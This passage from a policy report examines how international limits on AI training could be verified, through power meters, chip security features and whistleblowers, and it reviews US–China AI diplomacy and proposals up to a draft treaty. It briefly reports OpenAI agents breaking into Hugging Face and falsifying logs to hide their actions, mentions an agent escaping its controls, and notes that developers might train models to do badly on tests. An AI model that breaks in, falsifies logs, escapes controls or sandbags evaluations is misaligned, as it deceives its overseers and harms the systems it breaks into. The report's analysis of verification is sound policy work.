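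An owner could defeat this check by secretly training a model while inspectors recorded their examples of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level, the program missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the system with hidden training of their own. The experiment used a very small model (168 million parameters). An alarm also showed only that the chip was doing undeclared work, which might not be training.

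One meter for a whole data centre would be cheaper than a probe on every chip. Large training runs switch between calculating and communicating about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for that rhythm in simulated data and detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, evaded detection in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings but in no more than 13 per cent of day-long ones. In small tests, it also raised the compute needed to reach the same quality by 93 to 267 per cent. The method hasn't been tested on data from a real data centre, where other machines with a similar rhythm could set off false alarms.

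Power readings are much worse at showing how much computation was done, because the energy per operation depends on the number format and the values in the calculation, and the owner chooses both. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested Nvidia's older A100 chips and found that, in the worst case, a meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster, less precise number format. The 116 per cent is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule designed to use the same energy as the declared work alone still hid at least 41 per cent.

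When inspectors could rerun the declared work and other restrictions applied, the upper limit fell to 5.9 per cent in the most favourable case. Even that would in theory leave a country with 5 million H100e room for more than 20 runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Inspectors can therefore use power meters to decide where to look, but not to account for a country's compute.

The sensors could also reveal secrets. Researchers have used similar physical signals to work out a model's design and reconstruct users' text, so an owner would want strict limits on what the raw recordings contained and where they went.

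### Security features inside the chip

A chip has direct access to its own calculations, so its records could be much more precise than a power reading. Many chips already have secure boot, which is meant to let them start only with approved software. That software could sign a certificate for every job, listing the model, code and data the chip used. Another feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing each other the data. An inspector could then learn that a model passed a test without seeing the model.

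Britain's AI Security Institute piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. All the participants were cooperating, so the pilot didn't show whether the technology could withstand a government trying to break it. Such technology has a poor security record. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Engineers often can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust American-designed chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's.

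Some designs prevent a chip from running any job that lacks a licence. This could restrict even a hidden data centre, but whoever controlled the licences could also shut down a rival's computers in a crisis. Baker and colleagues mention requiring several parties to approve any such action.

A separate security processor beside the AI chip would avoid some of these problems, because both sides could examine a simpler device and wouldn't have to replace the chips. A sealed case could destroy the AI chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. But in 2024 research on these devices received only $4.1 million in grants, roughly the price of 140 H100s.

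### Asking the people who run the chips

Developing a frontier model usually takes hundreds of people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to an early version of Gemini. Inspectors could interview such people, and a whistleblower programme could offer them money and anonymity. If each of 300 employees independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would again be 95 per cent.

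A government could reduce the chance that someone informs to 26 per cent by using only 30 people, and reduce it further by choosing the most loyal ones and watching them closely. Employees' decisions to inform also aren't independent, because a threat to punish informers frightens all of them at once. Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, so that an employer can't quietly silence anyone. Agreed limits on what inspectors can ask would protect trade secrets.

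Interviews need no new technology, so inspectors could start them almost immediately. However, interviews will become less useful if AI systems take over more of the engineering, because fewer people will know what a cluster is doing.

### Why use six layers?

Baker and colleagues combine these methods with spying by national intelligence agencies into six "layers". In principle, each layer could by itself confirm the declared work, check that it follows the rules, and find undeclared work and hidden chips. A cheater can defeat a layer by beating its weakest check, but has to defeat all six layers to avoid being caught.

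| Layer | What could defeat it | Experience by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A design flaw or a dishonest chipmaker | Commercial versions and a pilot among cooperating partners |
| Network taps | Encrypted traffic or a hidden connection | Published designs |
| Power and other physical sensors | Work that uses little energy or imitates permitted work | Tests on individual chips, and simulations |
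| Whistleblowers | Loyal or frightened staff | Long use in other fields |
| Interviews | Staff who lie convincingly | Long use in nuclear inspections |
| National intelligence | Good counter-intelligence | Routine use by governments |

The layers should fail independently because they depend on different things. A flaw in a chip doesn't affect a power meter outside it, and a flaw in either doesn't affect what an employee knows. The layers also protect one another. For example, a state would need engineers to tamper with its chips, and one of those engineers might reveal it.

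If each of the six layers had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation and all were independent, together they would miss only 1.6 per cent of violations. But some of the layers share weaknesses. Network taps and power sensors would probably both need trusted clusters to rerun the declared work, and whistleblowing, interviews and human spies all work less well against a small, loyal team. If the six layers were only as effective as three independent ones, they would miss 12.5 per cent of violations.

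### How close are these methods to use?

In their review, first released in late 2024, Scher and Thiergart concluded that the vast majority of the methods needed years of research. The 2026 experiments have made power sensing more credible, but they used single chips or simulations rather than a working data centre with thousands of chips. Kimpson's disguises also didn't adapt to his detector.

Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic about export controls. They describe checks, including some on how buyers use chips, that could be in place in about a year. But an export regulator has an easier job than a treaty inspector, because the regulator can refuse to let a company buy more chips, and the inspector might face a government that is helping the company cheat.

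Governments could start verification sooner if they gave inspectors more access. An inspector who can walk through a data centre, follow the cables and install cameras depends less on new technology. Scher and Thiergart think physical access could often substitute for methods that aren't ready, making verification possible even at short notice if governments wanted it badly enough.

### What about military data centres?

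Few armed forces would give a rival's inspectors that kind of access, since even a power meter might reveal a burst of planning before an attack. So states would probably ask to exclude military sites from inspection.

But an agreement that sets a compute threshold has to cover all compute above it, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. About 8,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40 per cent of their rated speed. El Capitan, the American nuclear-weapons supercomputer, could do it in just over two months. The 920,000 H100e that the Pentagon's 2027 request might buy would need about three days. A state could break the agreement by sending a company's engineers to an exempt data centre, without having to build a secret one.

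It would also be hard to decide which chips were military. The American armed forces rent some of their computing from cloud companies, so exempt military work might run in the same building as civilian work subject to inspection. A government could label almost any computing job military to keep inspectors away.

One solution would be to exempt military uses of finished models but not large training runs. Developers would train big models only in inspected or jointly trusted facilities, and armed forces would then copy them to their own sites. They could adapt the models there with secret data, so no war plans would have to enter those facilities. This adaptation usually takes far less computation than the original training. Inspectors would still need to know that nobody was doing large training runs at the exempt sites. Slow connections between groups of chips might provide some assurance,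 and inspectors could check the wiring before the military moved in.

States could also limit the number of exempt chips. Inspectors would count the chips at the gate without going inside, much as American and Soviet inspectors monitored missiles leaving a factory. Nuclear safeguards are a partial precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel submarines, but they must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency how much they hold outside safeguards.

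A cap of 5,000 H100e would stretch a run of 10^26 FLOP to about 19 months, which would give other countries time to notice and respond. But El Capitan alone has almost nine times as many chips as the cap allows. If the agreement instead permitted training runs of up to 10^27 FLOP, El Capitan would need nearly two years to exceed the limit, but every company could train more powerful models too. Like any limit on chips, the cap would have to fall as algorithms improved.

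Armed forces might accept a low cap if most of their AI didn't need large training runs. Baker and colleagues note that small models may often be enough for narrow military tasks. The difficult case is a government that wants to secretly train its own frontier model to plan campaigns or break into computer networks, because its rivals would most want the agreement to cover that kind of project.

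## What have governments agreed on AI so far, and what is proposed?

As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force limits how many AI chips a country may own or how large a model its developers may train. The closest is a European Union law that applies in all 27 member countries. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries serious risks if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law does not cap model size, and it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

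The United States and China have promised each other much less. Since 2024 they have agreed to talk about AI, keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents.

### From Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, relayed in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), each side described the risks it saw and what it was doing about them. China also complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and the Chinese delegation came from the country's technology ministries,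 planning agency and internet regulator. The foreign ministry named nobody from either country's armed forces, though its list may be incomplete.

The most specific promise came six months later, when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary made the same point.

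The promise covers only the final decision. Suppose a president has ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, and the warning comes from an AI system nobody has time to question. The president would still make the decision, but the system would have largely determined it. Neither government has explained how much human judgement "control" requires, and neither would let the other inspect its nuclear command system. The promise was probably easy for both sides to make, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its weapons.

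Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. Neither government's account of the summit explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that five days after the talks, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in answer to a question that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. The dialogue would resume the talks that the two countries held in Geneva two years earlier.

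When Xi visited Washington in late September, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to call the technology "super intelligence", according to the White House's account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it means fake, and the American name for the talks is the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), keeps the usual name for the technology but also describes an incident channel and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a round due in November.

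The White House gave no date for opening the channel. It also did not say clearly which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to reveal, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the announcement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two countries also agreed at the same summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

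In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the presidents' next meeting would advance the dialogue.

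### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Bessent called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

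In the same interview Bessent also gave a narrower version, saying that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A rule that people must take part in every military decision would require an officer to be involved each time an AI system picks a target. Under the narrower version, a general could order an offensive and leave AI to choose all the targets in it.

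"Involved" is vague too, because an officer who watches a screen and can press a stop button is involved in some sense. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and American officials could argue that such systems are consistent with the promise. Bessent didn't say what makes an operation "major".

The Chinese account is much more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The article doesn't mention military uses of AI. Xi had used similar words at the White House in September, when he also spoke of AI serving people's well-being. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the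 Chinese text also includes a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI. That text is consistent with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm the military promise.

The White House had not published an American text when RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) reported on the meeting that day. The Epoch Times asked the White House about the agreement but had no reply by the time it published (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country.

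The only public evidence for the military promise is therefore one official's television interview, while both governments have included the narrower Lima promise in their statements. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since he was at the table when the meeting began. Presidents often agree in general terms and leave the wording to their staff. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could publish wording they both accept.

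It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place, since neither the Reuters report nor the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions it.

None of the five steps is a treaty or provides for inspections. They differ in how well an outsider could tell whether each side was keeping its commitments.

| Step | What the two sides said they would do | What outsiders could check |
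|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange views on AI risks | Whether officials met |
| Lima, November 2024 | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Almost nothing, because command systems are secret |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Hold a government dialogue on AI | Whether talks followed |
| Washington, September 2026 | Hold a round of talks in November and open an incident channel | Whether officials meet and the channel opens |
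| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Cooperate more on AI; by Bessent's account, keep people involved in major military actions | Very little without a published text |

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi later on 19 November. The three presidents declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable. If those discussions happen, an obvious subject would be a three-way version of the Lima statement, which Russia wasn't part of.

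### Rules for military AI in other forums

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries endorsed a general call for responsible use, including the United States and China. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. Under the blueprint, states should keep people involved in actions critical to informing a nuclear decision as well as in carrying it out, so it goes further than the Lima statement and would cover the missile warning in my example. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not.

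The United States issued its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in 2023. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing countries agree to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, to test systems throughout their working lives and to be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. An early version contained a promise on nuclear weapons, which the State Department removed before other countries signed up. Like the REAIM texts, the declaration isn't legally binding and has no inspectors.

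The United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons could eventually produce binding rules. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that many military drones are not autonomous and that some autonomous weapons use no AI. Humanitarian law already applies to all these weapons, so an army must still distinguish civilians from combatants. Countries disagree about whether autonomous weapons also need their own treaty.

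The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 members that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. A review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Government experts now have two years to develop "an instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" because members had talked for over ten years without agreeing to draft anything.

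Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. Supporters could turn to the UN General Assembly, where 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee vote in October, or write a treaty among themselves. But a treaty without the main military powers would not cover many of the weapons that worry its supporters.

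On the last scheduled day of the Geneva conference, Bessent described the agreement on human involvement. Washington's acceptance of that agreement is compatible with its resistance to a treaty on weapons that attack without human involvement only if his narrower version is the right one. In that version, the promise applies to launching major operations and does not cover individual weapons. A country that had accepted human involvement in every military decision would have little reason to resist such a treaty, although it might still object to being legally bound.

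### What Washington and Beijing say about slowing down

After the September summit Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead over China at a year or more, perhaps two, and said that a country in front has no reason to open up to the one behind. He had earlier called warnings of an AI catastrophe a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*

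Trump's language softened a little in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he still warned that regulation could hold back innovation. But after the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they didn't destroy trillions of dollars in value. He also repeated that whoever wins in AI wins overall. He seems willing to accept some safety rules that would not slow American companies down.

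If the United States really is a year ahead, as Trump says, it could spend three months on extra testing and still be nine months ahead. It could also report an accident to Beijing without handing over any technology. This reply to Trump's argument is weaker if the lead is smaller than he thinks. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He thinks the September results may be nearly all the relationship can support for now.

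Bessent gives a different reason for speed. He says attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models and the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The argument is partly persuasive, because a defender with better models can find and repair weaknesses sooner. But this defence depends on the new models doing what their developers intend, and OpenAI's agents carried out the year's best-known break-in.

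Xi's public position sounds more favourable to restraint. He asks for coordination and human control, and in 2024 Chinese officials said they wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. But China does not offer to limit its own training runs or chips in any of these statements. A country that is behind loses little by calling for caution, especially if the other side would have to do most of the slowing down. Trump makes this argument about China: "They want to stop our progress because we're leading."

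China's main complaint is that Washington talks about shared dangers while restricting China's access to chips. Chinese experts quoted after the Geneva talks said the United States should give up "technological protectionism" and look for common solutions. American officials could reply that the chip controls and the talks serve different purposes, and both countries agreed to the incident channel while the controls were in force. A limit on AI training would be harder to separate from the dispute over chips.

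China has consistently refused three-way talks with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. It could object to numerical limits on compute for a similar reason, since the United States hosts far more.

### Warning each other about accidents

The least demanding proposals build on the September agreement and would not require anyone to stop development. The two governments would agree on common terms for AI risks, tell each other about serious incidents and compare safety practices.

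The main benefit would be to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July falsified logs to hide what they were doing. If they had broken into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might reasonably have suspected American intelligence. A prompt message from the US government could have helped, if they believed it.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a useful precedent. Each promised to tell the other immediately about an accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Each had good reason to keep the promise, because its rival might otherwise think a war had begun.

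Before Washington and Beijing can alert each other to AI incidents, they have to decide what counts as one. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a Chinese website and did no damage would be reportable by Triolo's standard but probably not by Chan's. If the two governments used different standards, one would sometimes not report an incident that the other expected to hear about.

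Governments can also report only what they know. Triolo points out that each country would first need rules requiring its big AI companies to tell the government about serious incidents. Even an honest company may be slow to understand what happened. OpenAI took about a week after the Hugging Face attack to conclude that its own agents had probably carried it out. The channel would therefore need to carry early, uncertain warnings, such as "this may be ours and we are investigating".

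Some incidents would be too serious for technical staff to handle alone. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that both presidents should be told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems. She distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments have reason to admit accidents but not attacks, so an attacker could use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident. Accident reports would still be useful, because the other side could compare them with its own evidence.

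A hotline also works only if both sides answer it. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks an AI channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A rival could use a detailed report on how an agent escaped its controls to learn what the agent can do, and perhaps how to attack the company that built it.

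Comparing test methods raises a similar problem, because checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires questions and answers that would be useful to a weapon-maker. The two governments could start by comparing how they organise tests and leave out the dangerous content. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

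### Preparing to check a future agreement

Any agreement to limit AI would need verification, and most of the methods for it are still unfinished. In 2026, the Institute for Progress, the think tank that estimated China's compute, and others recommended that governments prepare verification in advance. Preparing would not commit a government to any limit, so even one that opposes a slowdown could support it. It would also shorten the wait for a verifiable agreement if a serious accident changed leaders' minds.

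The United States and China could, for example, install power meters and a trusted cluster at a small data centre in a third country. Each side's engineers would try to hide a training run while the other side's engineers tried to find it. They could use an old, public model so that neither side risked its secrets.

Officials might object that engineers who learn to detect cheating also learn how to cheat, which is true and a reason to keep some findings private. But a state planning to cheat can run such experiments on its own, while inspectors gain most from working on equipment they know the other side has examined. Governments could also use endless preparation as an excuse for not agreeing to anything, much as members of the UN convention spent a decade discussing autonomous weapons. A schedule of public tests would make it harder to stall in this way.

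### Slowing down together

In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for developers to coordinate the pace of frontier AI development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic developed the idea in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate how fast it moves, and governments would then cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment.

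Evaluators inside a company can see its models before release, as well as those it never releases. They could warn that a new model was too capable for its safeguards, or confirm to a competitor that the company was keeping to an agreed pace. This matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company is more tempted to race ahead when progress is hidden. Outside evaluators can't do the same for two governments unless both trust them, and Beijing is unlikely to trust evaluators chosen by American companies.

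Competition law also complicates industry coordination, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a court might not accept safety as a justification. A government could solve this by authorising the agreement or by setting the pace itself. Trump's position makes either unlikely in the near future, although the "moderate regulations" he mentioned might leave room for a smaller measure.

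The Pentagon objected to pacing on the grounds that the United States shouldn't disarm alone. Amodei's plan partly accommodates this objection by ending with international cooperation. But the order of its steps is awkward for a government that fears China, because American companies would begin to slow down before anyone knew whether Chinese companies would. The first slowdown could instead be short and continue only if China matched it. American officials would then need a way to verify what Chinese companies were doing.

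Before anyone can agree on "pace", they also have to define it. A limit on the size of training runs is easy to state but doesn't account for better algorithms. A required delay between finishing a model and releasing it gives testers time but doesn't stop the company from using the model internally to build the next one. A rule based on test results is most closely tied to the danger, but a developer might train its model to do badly on the test.

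### A treaty with fixed limits

The most demanding proposal is the draft treaty on superintelligence that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, released in November 2025. It would ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using today's models, and developers could train an existing model further with up to 10^23 FLOP. Countries would have to register clusters of 16 or more H100 chips, which inspectors could monitor.

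These are very low limits. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 500 times the ban's threshold. The threshold for clusters follows from similar arithmetic. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 16 H100s perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

in a year, so they would need about five years to reach 10^24. Someone who secretly linked ten such clusters could do it in six months, if ordinary internet connections were fast enough. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars, so the register would cover many universities and medium-sized companies as well as the giants.

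The thresholds make sense if nobody knows how much computation is dangerous and better methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given capability. If that amount fell by two-thirds a year, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve in three years what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. This solves the problem in principle, but inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can tell what a researcher is working on.

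The treaty would set the same ceiling on training for every member. This avoids one cause of the naval treaty's collapse, which was that Japan had to accept a smaller fleet than the United States. But each side could still see the rule as favouring the other, because American companies would give up more planned development and China would have to accept whatever advantage existing American models had.

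Neither government supports the draft, and Trump's refusal to slow AI development rules it out for now. Critics such as Dodge and Hochberg would also argue that China would sign it and cheat. Supporters can answer that the draft monitors chips for this reason, but undeclared chips would remain a serious problem. The limits are so low that even a small hidden cluster could exceed them. A thousand H100s, too few for satellites to find reliably, could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

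Under the draft, countries would also give up most further progress in AI, including any medical and economic benefits it would bring. As in Roussel and colleagues' model, a government's willingness to accept this would depend largely on how likely it thought a disaster was.
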